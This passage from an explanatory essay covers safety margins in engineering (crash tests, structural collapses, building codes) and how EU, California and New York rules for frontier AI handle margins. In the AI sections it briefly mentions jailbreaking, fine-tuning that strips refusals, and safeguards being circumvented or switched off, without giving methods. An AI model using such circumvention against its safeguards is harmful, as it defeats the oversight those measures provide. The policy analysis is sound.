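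IIHS researchers found that crashes involving only a front corner accounted for nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that seriously injured or killed people in the front seats of well-rated cars (Cicchino, 2012, *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*). In August 2012, IIHS published the first results of a "small overlap" test, in which only 25% of the car's front hits a rigid barrier. Federal standards did not require this test. IIHS tested 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury 2012 models sold in the United States. Two earned good ratings, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor. The cars rated poor were the Mercedes-Benz C-Class, the Lexus IS and ES, and the Audi A4 (Claims Journal, 2012).

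The cars were going no faster than in the older test. With only 25% overlap, the barrier misses most of the structure that engineers designed to crumple and absorb energy, so the wheel, door pillar and passenger compartment take the impact. A car with a great deal of spare strength in the older test could therefore have very little in the new one.

Manufacturers responded quickly, and by 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 models. Nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating. IIHS next ran the crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings. Its *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that one would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

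The Toyota RAV4 was the poor one. Its structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the passenger compartment than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open. The RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue had visibly different structures on the left and right. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but also performed much worse on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker material only on the driver's side.

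Not every difference came from designing to the test. The small gaps for the Hyundai Tucson and Honda CR-V could have been normal variation between tests, and the supports for the steering wheel and pedals stiffen the driver's side. IIHS had also encouraged makers to improve the driver's side first if that let them improve more models sooner.

But the same engineers also repeated the older 40% test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the right side of the car, so makers who sell worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test at the time. The difference is strong evidence that the tests influenced which side makers strengthened.

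### Changing a test that everyone passes

IIHS added an official passenger-side test in 2017. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars tested earned good ratings, according to AutoConnectedCar's *IIHS Increases Right Standards for Passengers in 2018 Vehicles*. The institute has since replaced several other tests that almost every model passed.

| First results | What was new | Results | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
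|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 25% of the front, driver's side | 11 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2016 (research) | the same crash, passenger's side | 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2021 | side crash with 82% more energy | 20 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 2022 | a dummy in the back seat | 15 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2026 | whiplash at two speeds, more measurements | 18 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 3 |

Only 10 of these 71 results were good, although nearly all such vehicles were earning good ratings in the established tests of their time.

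The 2021 side test comes closest to loading a wing further. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021) describes a heavier barrier that hits the car at 37 miles per hour instead of 31, with 82% more energy. All 20 SUVs had good structure scores in the old test but only eight did in the new one, so most could not absorb that much extra energy and still score well. The comparison is inexact because the new barrier also has a different face, which bends around the pillar between the doors.

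IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022) explains that engineers kept the speed, barrier and overlap the same as in 1995 but added a second dummy behind the driver. The passenger compartments of all 15 SUVs held up well, but nine SUVs earned a poor rating because the rear passenger's head, neck and chest were at high risk. The old crash had posed the same danger, but the test didn't measure it because there was no dummy in the back.

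The newest test, from January 2026, replaces a whiplash test that IIHS dropped in 2022. The old test simulated a rear impact at 20 miles per hour, and the new one adds a second run at 30 (IIHS, 2026). The Hyundai Tucson and Mazda CX-50 were among the three models rated poor. Two months later, both won the institute's highest award for 2026, whose criteria do not include whiplash (IIHS, 2026).

These first results probably make cars look less safe than they would be in a randomly chosen crash, because IIHS designs new tests around the ways people are still being hurt, where it expects to find weakness. Even so, most midsize SUVs did well in the tougher side test, as the title of IIHS's *Most midsize SUVs perform well in new side test* indicates.

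### Two questions to ask about any test

Anyone judging spare strength from a test report should ask whether the maker knew the test in advance and whether the test continued until something failed.

| | Test stopped at a set load | Test continued to failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Maker knew the test** | The system is at least as strong as the test required (787 airframe, pressure vessel) | The system's real strength in a mode its maker designed for (777 wing) |
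| **Maker did not know the test** | Whether it can bear one load its maker may not have designed for (small overlap, 2012) | The system's real strength in a mode its maker may not have designed for |

A maker who knows the test will put strength where the test measures it, so a pass is weak evidence of strength elsewhere. Passing an unfamiliar test is better evidence of general strength, which is one reason red teams try attacks that an AI model's developers did not prepare for.

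To judge whether a maker knew about a test in advance, a reviewer can compare when the tester published the method with when the maker fixed the design. Even if the design came first, the maker may have found the danger itself. Cicchino describes IIHS as the first organisation other than a car maker to use the small overlap test for consumer ratings in the United States and Europe, so a good result in 2012 could reflect a maker's own testing as well as general strength. A test is also unfamiliar only when it is first used. By 2016, a good small overlap rating on the driver's side revealed little about the other side of the car.

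IIHS runs its crash tests at fixed speeds, so even a surprising pass doesn't show how much spare strength a car has. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so a crash at 50 miles per hour has 56% more energy than one at 40. A car with a good rating at 40 might protect its driver at 50 or might fail at 42.

### Why known tests are still worth having

When testers publish their methods, makers know what to improve. If the tester has chosen a type of crash that kills many people, designing to the test saves lives. The Honda HR-V earned poor ratings in both the 2021 side test and the 2022 back-seat test. By 2026 it had won the highest award, which requires good ratings in both.

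Buyers add to the pressure. After the Volvo S60 did well in the first small overlap test, 158 dealers reported selling 376 of them in the following week, up from 267 the week before the announcement. That 41% rise overstates the effect, because the week before was slow. Among dealers with figures for all four weeks, sales after the announcement were only 16% higher than three weeks earlier.

The best evidence for known tests is the number of deaths they appear to have prevented. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, compared death rates in vehicles with good ratings and in vehicles with lower ones. They then estimated how many more people would have died each year if the share of good vehicles had stayed where it was when each test began:

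lives saved = F × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

F is the number of deaths that year, E is the proportion by which a good rating lowers the death rate, G is the share of rated vehicles with a good rating, and G₀ is the starting share. If 1,000 people died, a good rating lowered the death rate by 20%, and the share with a good rating had risen from 10% to 60%, the tests would have saved 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.88, or about 114 lives.

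| Test | Estimated lives saved, 1999–2024 |
|---|---|
| Front, 40% overlap | 24,920 |
| Side | 18,224 |
| Front, 25% overlap, driver's side | 3,592 |
| Roof strength | 1,432 |
| Front, 25% overlap, passenger's side | 185 |

The total is 48,352. IIHS was evaluating its own programme, and the calculation does not adjust for driver age or vehicle weight. Safer drivers may choose better-rated cars, which would make the tests look more effective than they are. The estimate for the 40% overlap test, about half of the total, is the least certain. An earlier study that Schumacher and colleagues cite found that drivers of vehicles rated good had 34% lower odds of death than drivers of vehicles rated poor across all the crashes it examined, but its margin of error included no effect.

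The case for the side test is stronger because a separate study found that drivers of vehicles with good ratings were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of vehicles with poor ratings. For the driver's side small overlap test, a study that did adjust for vehicle weight and driver demographics found a 12% lower risk of death in frontal crashes (IIHS, *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*, 2023). Using 12% in the formula would cut the estimate of 3,592 lives saved by nearly half, but the total by only 3% or 4%. The true number of lives saved could be well below 48,000 and still be in the tens of thousands.

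## Sorting failures by whether more strength would have helped

After a bridge or a building falls, people often call for a higher safety factor. Whether that would have prevented the disaster depends on why the structure failed, and an investigator can usually find out by asking four questions in order:

1. Did the system, as built, meet the rules in force when the authorities approved it? If not, it was never compliant.
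2. Did those rules include a check for the way it failed? If not, they omitted the failure mode.
3. Did the rules suit a system of that size and type, and the threats of its day? If not, technology had outgrown them.
4. Did the load grow or the strength shrink after approval? If so, the margin had been shrinking while the certificate stayed the same.

If none of these explains the failure, the load exceeded the strength the rule required, and a larger safety factor is the obvious remedy. In every other case, the investigator can redo the design calculation with a higher required factor, such as one 50% larger, and check whether the part that failed would have been stronger and, if so, whether it would have been strong enough to survive.

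### Approved but never compliant

On 17 July 1981, two walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell on a crowd and killed 114 people. The walkways hung one above the other from steel rods. Each rod passed through a hollow steel beam under the walkway, and a nut and washer below the beam held the beam up. Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues (1982) concluded in *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* that the beams had given way around the nuts.

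The approved drawings showed continuous rods from the ceiling through both walkways, so each beam passed only its own load to the rod. During construction, the steel fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones and hung the lower walkway from the beams of the upper one. This doubled the load on the upper connections. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect stamped the new drawings.

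The table gives loads in kips (1 kip is 1,000 pounds) for the most heavily loaded connections.

| | Original drawings | As built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load under the city's code | 20.3 | 40.7 |
| Strength the code implied (load × 1.67) | 33.9 | 68 |
| Average strength, estimated from tests | 20.5 | 18.6 |
| Share of the implied strength | 60% | 27% |
| Heaviest load on the evening of the collapse | 11.5 | 21.4 |

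The connections were barely strong enough for the walkways' own weight. The load that evening, with an estimated 63 people on the two walkways, was about half the design load.

The original design also violated the code, but it would have held that evening, with a safety factor of about 1.8 (20.5 / 11.5). The code's safety margin was therefore large enough to cover the first mistake, but the change of rods used up the rest.

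A stricter code would probably not have prevented the walkway collapse. If the code had required a safety factor of 2.5, the connections would have needed to hold 102 kips, but they would still have held only 18.6 because nobody who stamped the drawings had enforced the existing requirement.

Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey block of flats in Surfside, Florida, stood for 40 years before part of it collapsed on 24 June 2021, killing 98 people. In technical findings published in June, ahead of its final report, NIST (2026) concluded that the failure most likely began three weeks before the collapse, when the concrete slab of the pool deck broke around the top of a garage column. A second connection failed about two weeks later. Neighbouring connections took over the load until they failed too.

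An engineering firm hired by the investigators repeated the original design calculations and found widespread violations of the building code of the time. In some places, the design provided less than half the required strength. The builders weakened the structure further by setting the upper layer of steel bars about 2 inches below the surface instead of the specified ¾ inch and, in places, running two bars over a column where the drawings called for four. Corrosion later reduced the strength, and heavy planters and new paving added load. But most of the shortfall dated from the design and construction. One of the investigation's leaders said the margins were "too narrow from the start" when NIST (2026) released the findings.

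A larger factor does help against this sort of mistake if the error is proportional. Suppose a code builds in an overall factor of 1.7 and a designer provides half the required strength. The slab can carry only 85% of its design load, although it may stand for decades if the full load never arrives. If the code had built in a factor of 2.5, the same error would have left the slab with a factor of 1.25, but every correctly designed slab would also have to be 47% stronger.

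Independent checking is much cheaper. Another engineer could have done calculations like the firm's before construction, and an inspector with a tape measure could have found the misplaced bars before the concrete was poured. No surviving records show whether an inspector saw them. In the earlier example of a design error in one structural member per 1,000, the errors added about 4 failures per 100,000 members. A checker who caught nine errors in ten would reduce that to about 0.4. The checker does have to redo the calculation, since the Hyatt drawings carried three stamps but evidently had not been properly checked.

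### Compliant, but in the wrong failure mode

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Othmar Ammann, Theodore von Kármán and Glenn Woodruff investigated the collapse for the federal government and found that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces, including wind, that designers usually considered at the time.

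A steady wind of 42 miles per hour exerts less than a fifth of the pressure of one at 100, so the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had plenty of strength against being pushed sideways, but it failed by twisting. The deck was only 39 feet wide on a span of 2,800 feet, with solid girders 8 feet deep along its edges. Once the deck began to twist, its movement changed the airflow in a way that added energy with each cycle.

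A larger safety factor on the static wind load would have strengthened the sideways bracing of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which was already strong enough. The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, has open trusses 33 feet deep that make the deck much stiffer and let the wind through. Engineers tested models of it in a wind tunnel before building it.

British rules required the cabin of the Comet, the first jet airliner in service, to withstand twice its working pressure, and the manufacturer, de Havilland, designed it for two and a half times. Two Comets still broke up over the Mediterranean in 1954, after about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. The official inquiry under Lord Cohen blamed metal fatigue in the cabin, where stress was concentrated around openings such as windows.

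De Havilland had tested a section of the Comet for fatigue, and it had survived about 18,000 pressure cycles. But engineers had already strength-tested the same section at about twice the working pressure. That load permanently stretched the metal at the most stressed points. When they released the pressure, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed those points. This compression offset part of the tension in every later cycle and delayed the cracks. The airliners in service had never undergone such a high load, so they lacked this accidental protection. After the accidents, government engineers put a complete Comet in a water tank and cycled its cabin pressure. It failed after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights.

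More strength would have delayed the Comet's failure. If fatigue life varies with the inverse fifth power of stress, which is plausible for aluminium, a skin 25% thicker would have lasted 1.25⁵, or about three times, as long. The aircraft that failed after 900 flights would have lasted about 2,750, or roughly five years at the same rate of flying. A fatigue test on a fresh cabin would have revealed the danger before the Comet carried passengers. Later designers added strips that stop a crack before it can open the whole cabin, and airlines inspect for cracks at fixed intervals.

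Adding strength in the wrong place can make a structure less safe. Engineers expected steel frames with welded joints to survive severe earthquakes because their beams would bend and absorb energy. After the Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles in January 1994, inspectors found cracked joints between beams and columns in more than 100 such buildings, though none had collapsed. Research funded by the Federal Emergency Management Agency found that some joints had broken while the frame was still almost undamaged, before the beams could bend as intended.

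A stronger beam passes more force to the weld before bending. Steel stronger than its specified minimum therefore increased the danger to these welds, though the same excess was probably one source of spare strength in the nuclear plants described earlier. The remedies included tougher weld metal and cutting away part of the beam's flanges a short distance from the column. The cut weakens the beam but protects the joint by making the beam bend there instead.

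Ronan Point, a 22-storey tower in east London, opened in 1968, and one corner collapsed from top to bottom two months later. A gas explosion in a kitchen on the 18th floor blew out the wall panels that supported the flats above. Those flats fell, and their weight brought down the ones below. Four people died. The official inquiry found that the explosion was not unusually violent and that no rule had required the designers to consider what would happen if the building lost a wall.

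Britain's new rules of 1970 required designers of tall buildings either to show that the building would survive the loss of any one structural member with only limited damage, or to make that member strong enough to resist a pressure of 34 kilonewtons per square metre. An ordinary design wind pressure is roughly 1 kilonewton per square metre, so no normal safety factor on wind load would have saved the walls.

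When demolition contractors took Ronan Point apart floor by floor in 1986, observers found badly made joints between its panels. The tower was therefore probably not fully compliant either, but the rule would still have been missing if the joints had been well made.

### Rules that technology has outgrown

British rules set the number of lifeboats on a ship by its tonnage. Ships of 10,000 tons or more were in the top category, which required 16 boats under davits (the cranes that lower them). The Titanic, at about 46,000 tons, was in the same category as a ship less than a quarter of its size.

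The boats under davits had to have a total volume of 5,500 cubic feet. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry explained that for an emigrant ship like the Titanic, the owners had to add three-quarters more in other boats or rafts, bringing the total to 9,625 cubic feet. At the official allowance of 10 cubic feet a person, that meant places for 962 people.

| | Places | Multiple of the requirement |
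|---|---|---|
| Required | 962 | 1 |
| Carried | 1,178 | 1.2 |
| Needed on the night of the sinking | 2,201 | 2.3 |
| Needed for a full ship | 3,547 | 3.7 |

Museums Worcestershire's *Not Enough Boats for All* (2021) notes that the Titanic had 216 more lifeboat places than the legal minimum. The ship exceeded the requirement by 22% but had places for only 54% of the people on board.

A larger factor would have helped, but a place for everyone would have required a factor of 2.3 on that voyage and 3.7 on a full ship. If the requirement had kept rising in proportion to tonnage above 10,000 tons, the Titanic would have needed about 4,450 places, more than enough for everyone it could carry. Yet a committee that reviewed the rules before the disaster proposed only 24 boats under davits for ships of 45,000 tons, according to a speaker in the May 1912 Commons debate (Hansard, 1912). Those boats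 would have held 1,560 people if each had 65 places, like the Titanic's standard lifeboats.

Sir Alfred Chalmers, a Board of Trade adviser, defended the rule at the inquiry. He said that the department had no right to impose new requirements while the safety record was clean, and that the disaster taught no lessons because it was extraordinary. His successor thought the ship should have had at least 26 boats (both opinions are reported in the West Coast Times' *The Titanic Inquiry*, 1912). A clean record is good evidence while ships stay much the same, and Ellingwood argues likewise for basing building codes on past practice. But it is weak evidence about a ship four times larger than those in the top category when the table began. Lord Mersey, who led the inquiry, severely criticised the Board for failing to update its rules, according to the October debate in Hansard (1912).

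More lifeboats alone would not have saved everyone on the Titanic. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry counted 1,178 lifeboat places in *Account of the Saving and Rescue of Those Who Survived*, but just over 700 people survived. Many boats left partly empty because the crew was poorly organised. According to the inquiry's chapter on the *Board of Trade's Administration*, the ship's bulkheads exceeded the standard a committee recommended in 1894, but more watertight compartments would probably have kept it afloat longer. A rule that requires regular drills and a lifeboat place for every person does not need revision when ships grow.

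A standard can also fall behind the people who attack the systems it covers. On 2 December 2026, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, three US cybersecurity bodies, announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained that each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies have not named the algorithms or published their methods.

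The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic had separately published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new attack falls far short of compromising either one. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards.

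The Titanic's rule failed because ships grew, whereas the companies say the weaknesses in the cryptography "have always existed". Cryptographers judge a system's strength by the work the best known attack would take, and they add a margin by using longer keys. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key, but a better attack may avoid most of that work. Depending on the attack, a longer key may restore the margin or add almost nothing, and outsiders cannot tell which is true of the unnamed algorithms.

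The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends some extra strength, namely the highest security level that each application can support. It also encourages systems that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that both would have to fail, and designs that let an owner replace a broken scheme quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their own older cryptography several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. NIST plans to retire quantum-vulnerable standards sooner but has given no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. Until it sets them, a system can comply with a standard that NIST wants people to abandon quickly.

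### Margin used up after approval

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past two rubber O-rings that should have sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. Gas had partly eroded some O-rings on earlier flights, and NASA kept flying the shuttle even though the design did not allow for any erosion.

In one case, the gas had eaten through a third of a ring's radius. Tests had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, and officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected in an appendix to its report. He compared the joint to a bridge that is supposed to carry its load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed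 and the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

Feynman objected that the figure of three compared the depth of erosion that would be fatal with the depth seen on one flight, rather than capacity with demand. Nobody understood what determined the depth on the next flight. If erosion varied by a factor of four between flights, a ring could go from eroding through a third of its radius to failing completely with no change in the rocket.

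A thicker ring would have taken longer to erode, but it would not have solved the problem on launch day, which was unusually cold. Cold rubber is slow to spring back and close a gap. The second ring was meant as a backup, but it was just as cold, and NASA had acknowledged in 1982 that it might not seal once the joint flexed under pressure. The redesigned joint had a metal lip to limit this flexing, a third ring and heaters. An inspection rule that treated any erosion as a reason to stop flying would have worked without any redesign.

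The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis fell into the Mississippi on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people. When it opened in 1967, some of its gusset plates, the steel sheets that join the beams of a truss, were only about half as thick as they should have been. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the designers had made an error that no reviewer caught. Renovations in 1977 and 1998 added a thicker concrete deck and heavier barriers, which made the bridge roughly a fifth heavier. On the day of the collapse, contractors had piled sand, gravel and equipment above the weakest plates.

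The bridge thus belongs both with the structures that never complied and with those that lost margin later. Suppose plates of the right thickness would have given a safety factor of 2.5 against the everyday load of 1967. Plates half as thick would give 1.25, and a fifth more load would reduce that to 1.04. The piles of gravel could then easily overload them. With the right plates, the factor would still have been about 2.1 after the same increase in load, so the ordinary required margin would have been enough.

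The state had opportunities to find the error. Each renovation was a reason to recalculate the strength of the whole bridge, but such calculations normally covered the beams and not the gusset plates, which were assumed to be stronger. Photographs from 1999 and 2003 showed that some plates had already bent, but inspectors were looking mainly for rust and fatigue cracks.

### What redundancy adds

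Redundancy, like the lifeboats in Hansson's example, helps a system survive the loss of a part whatever the cause. Suppose a building has 50 columns at ground level, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance every year of being destroyed by something nobody planned for, such as a truck crash or a gas explosion. The building will lose a column about once in 2,000 years. Making the columns 50% stronger may hardly change that rate. But if the building survives the loss of a column 95% of the time, the risk of collapse from this cause falls to 1 in 40,000 a year.

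Engineers check for this by removing one column from a computer model and seeing whether the load can reach the ground by another route, called an alternative load path. The remaining parts need spare strength to carry the added load. If four hangers share a load equally and one breaks, the other three each carry a third more. If there are only two hangers, the load on the remaining one doubles. A sudden break requires even more spare strength, because a suddenly applied load can briefly have up to twice the effect of the same load applied gradually.

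Marshall and colleagues found that all six connections on the Hyatt's upper walkway were close to failure and had no significant reserve. Losing any one would have brought down both walkways, so the six connections did not provide the redundancy they appeared to on a drawing. At Champlain Towers South, the neighbouring connections held for about three weeks after the first failure. Residents saw a cracked planter, a jammed gate and water running down a garage column, but nobody recognised these as signs that the deck was failing. Redundancy often gives such a warning, but the time is wasted if no one is responsible for acting on it.

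Tying a building together more firmly is a common way to create alternative load paths, but it can also spread a collapse. When the pool deck at Champlain Towers South fell, its beams tore concrete out of the joints at the foot of the tower. The middle of the tower then pulled the eastern part sideways until its columns failed. The western part survived because the falling floors tore away from it, in one area at a strong concrete wall and in another where the slab's upper layer of steel ended. NIST calculated that the slab would break where the steel ended before the western columns gave way.

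A designer therefore has to decide whether a damaged part should stay attached or break off. In a small building, or after the loss of a single column, strong ties are usually better. In a long building, a deliberate weak line between sections may save most of the people inside, as bulkheads do in a ship.

### Counting the buildings that survived

Investigators studied all the systems in this section because they failed. A list of failures makes spare strength look less useful than it is, because it leaves out the systems that spare strength saved. Suppose 1,000 compliant buildings meet a load above their design level in some year, and their safety factors save 990 of them. The other ten collapse, along with 20 others outside that group that had faults no extra strength would have fixed. Investigators would examine only the 30 collapses, and in two-thirds of them a larger safety factor would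 have been useless.

The Hyatt's third walkway is an example. It had the same kind of connection as the other two, with about half the strength the code implied, but it did not fall, and it appears in the record only because the other two fell.

Leaving out the cases without failures can also hide a danger. Before Challenger launched at 36°F (2°C), engineers and managers discussed whether cold had damaged O-rings on earlier flights. The flights with damage had taken place in both cold and warm weather, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The presidential commission added the flights without damage. Only four of 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above had damaged rings, while every launch below that temperature did.

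The best correction is to count every building exposed to the same storm or earthquake and compare those built before and after a code change. Florida tightened its building codes after Hurricane Andrew in 1992. After Hurricane Charley struck Charlotte County in 2004, the Institute for Business & Home Safety, a research body funded by insurers, compared claims for homes built before and after the county's stricter 1996 code. Owners of the newer homes filed 60% fewer claims, and the damage per square foot in those claims was 42% lower. Together, these figures mean losses were about 77% lower (1 − 0.4 × 0.58).

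Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018), in *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, used ten years of insurance data and found that Florida's statewide code had reduced wind losses by as much as 72%. They estimated that it saved about $6 for every $1 it added to construction costs. It is reassuring that the two studies agree, but some of the difference in losses between newer and older homes is due to age, because newer homes also have newer roofs, which resist wind better under any code.

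A more detailed comparison comes from Japan, where two very strong earthquakes struck the town of Mashiki in Kumamoto Prefecture within about 28 hours in April 2016. Researchers examined the wooden buildings in the town centre, and a government committee sorted them by the rules in force when they were built.

| Built | Buildings | Collapsed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before June 1981 | 759 | 214 | 28.2% |
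| June 1981 to May 2000 | 877 | 76 | 8.7% |
| From June 2000 | 319 | 7 | 2.2% |

The newest group had only seven collapses, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 4.5%, which is still well below 8.7%. Age also matters, because rot and termites weaken old timber. But age is less likely to explain the second drop, since many buildings on either side of 2000 were only a few years apart in age.

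In 1981, Japan required roughly 40% more wall to resist sideways forces in a typical two-storey wooden house, which is much like raising the safety factor. In 2000, it specified the metal connectors that hold posts and braces together and required builders to spread the walls evenly around the house to keep it from twisting. In Mashiki, the collapse rate fell by a factor of about 3 after the first change and about 4 after the second, so the rules about how the parts fit together seem to have prevented at least as large a share of the remaining collapses as the rule that made houses stronger.

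## Checking whether AI rules require a margin

The scaffold rule states a demand, a capacity and a factor of four in a single sentence. These three elements are harder to identify in rules for frontier AI models. The European Union's rules are the best place to start because they explicitly mention a safety margin.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Examples include chemical and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, conduct and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

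The article requires an AI provider to show that testers attacked the model and that the provider acted on the risks they found. It sets no result that the model must achieve and no limit on how much risk may remain. A boiler maker, by contrast, must show that each vessel holds 1.3 times its working pressure.

Most of the detail is in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, independent experts appointed by the Commission, wrote it. Signing the code is voluntary, and a provider may comply with the Act in some other way.

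### The margin clause

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a provider defines risk tiers for each systemic risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do. One tier might be the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin" that allows for three kinds of uncertainty:

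- The risk may grow after the assessment, for example because the model becomes more capable.
- The assessment may be too low, for example because weak elicitation did not bring out everything the model can do.
- The safeguards may fail because someone gets around them or switches them off.

This list resembles load and resistance factors, which also treat each source of uncertainty separately. It even includes how accurate similar assessments have been. But a building code gives a value for each factor, such as 1.6 for live load, and Measure 4.1 gives none. It requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but doesn't specify a size or unit.

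| | Scaffold rule | Code of Practice, risk tiers | Code of Practice, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | maximum intended load | the model's ability, as the provider measures it | attacks on the safeguards |
| **Capacity or limit** | load held without failing | a tier that the provider defines | the hardest attack the safeguards withstand |
| **Factor or margin** | 4 | "appropriate" | "sufficiently robust" |

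Suppose two providers use the same test, scored from 0 to 100, and both place a dangerous tier at 60. The first thinks better elicitation could add 5 points and later improvements another 8, so it will release a model only if it scores below 47. The second allows 1 point for elicitation and 2 for later improvements, so it will release a model that scores up to 57. Only the second provider would release a model that scores 52, though both have applied a safety margin. The second provider could also have placed the tier at 70 instead of 60.

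Scores out of 100 are more precise than the Code requires. Measure 3.4 lets a provider express its risk estimate in words such as "moderate" or "critical". A provider that uses only words can have a margin in its reasoning but can't state how large it is, because one word can't be subtracted from another.

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaking (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its training) and against fine-tuning that removes the model's refusals. The measure does not specify how skilled the attackers are, how long they have or how often they may succeed. A developer could therefore judge its filter sufficient whether it stops an amateur for an afternoon or a professional team for a month.

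Under Measure 6.1, the provider names the kinds of attacker that its security should stop from stealing the model. A nuclear operator has to meet a design-basis threat defined by the authorities, whereas an AI provider defines its own. The provider must still include outsiders and insiders and consider how capable its models are.

Measure 7.2 requires the provider to send a report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, before a model goes on the market. The report must justify the decision to proceed, include "details of the safety margins incorporated", and describe the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. In the European stress tests after Fukushima, most countries answered a similar request by claiming only that margins were sufficient. An AI provider could be equally vague, and the AI Office would have no required figure to compare its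 answer with.

Under the Code, a provider that finds a risk unacceptable still may not proceed until it has reduced the risk, and may have to withdraw a model already on sale. Providers must also review their whole risk framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if a serious incident suggests that it is inadequate. No Japanese rule required TEPCO to review its tsunami estimate in this way.

Samwald and colleagues state in the Code's objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A company's adherence to the Code is therefore good but incomplete evidence that it meets Article 55, which sets no margin.

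### What developers do with the clause

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that developers "often fail to incorporate safety margins" when they apply their thresholds. Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code, so she knows what the clause was for. But the paper gives this finding only one sentence, with no count of companies and no example of a missing margin. The finding also dates from April 2026, four months before the AI Office could fine anyone. It is a credible warning from people who know the field, but it can't show how common the problem is today.

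According to the same review, some companies don't release a model that crosses a threshold, while others apply stronger protections at each successive threshold. Either approach could include a margin, but outsiders can't easily compare the results.

Established industries have numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. A fleet that flies 50 million hours a year should then have such a failure no more than about once in 20 years. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Public authorities chose these figures, whereas AI developers choose their own thresholds and usually express them as capabilities rather than probabilities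 of harm.

### California, New York and the Paris Call

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, now takes the same approach. The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have set a required level of safety, though a vague one, but lawmakers dropped it when they amended the act.

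Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition identifies the harms a framework must address, much as a design basis identifies accidents, but it sets no maximum probability for them. A developer could comply whether it estimates the yearly chance of such a disaster at 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The firmest figures in either law are the deadlines for reporting a serious incident, normally 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

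Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, observe that California penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, not for missing a shared standard. The state also penalises missing reports and false statements, but none of these penalties depends on how safe the model is. A company that promises little and keeps its promise is less likely to be fined than one that promises a wide margin and falls slightly short, which gives lawyers a reason to keep numbers out of the framework.

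Six countries and ten companies signed the less demanding Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents and use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limit on risk.

| Rule | Binding? | What it fixes |
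|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | yes | a process: test, reduce risks, report |
| EU Code of Practice | voluntary | a process that must include a margin of unstated size |
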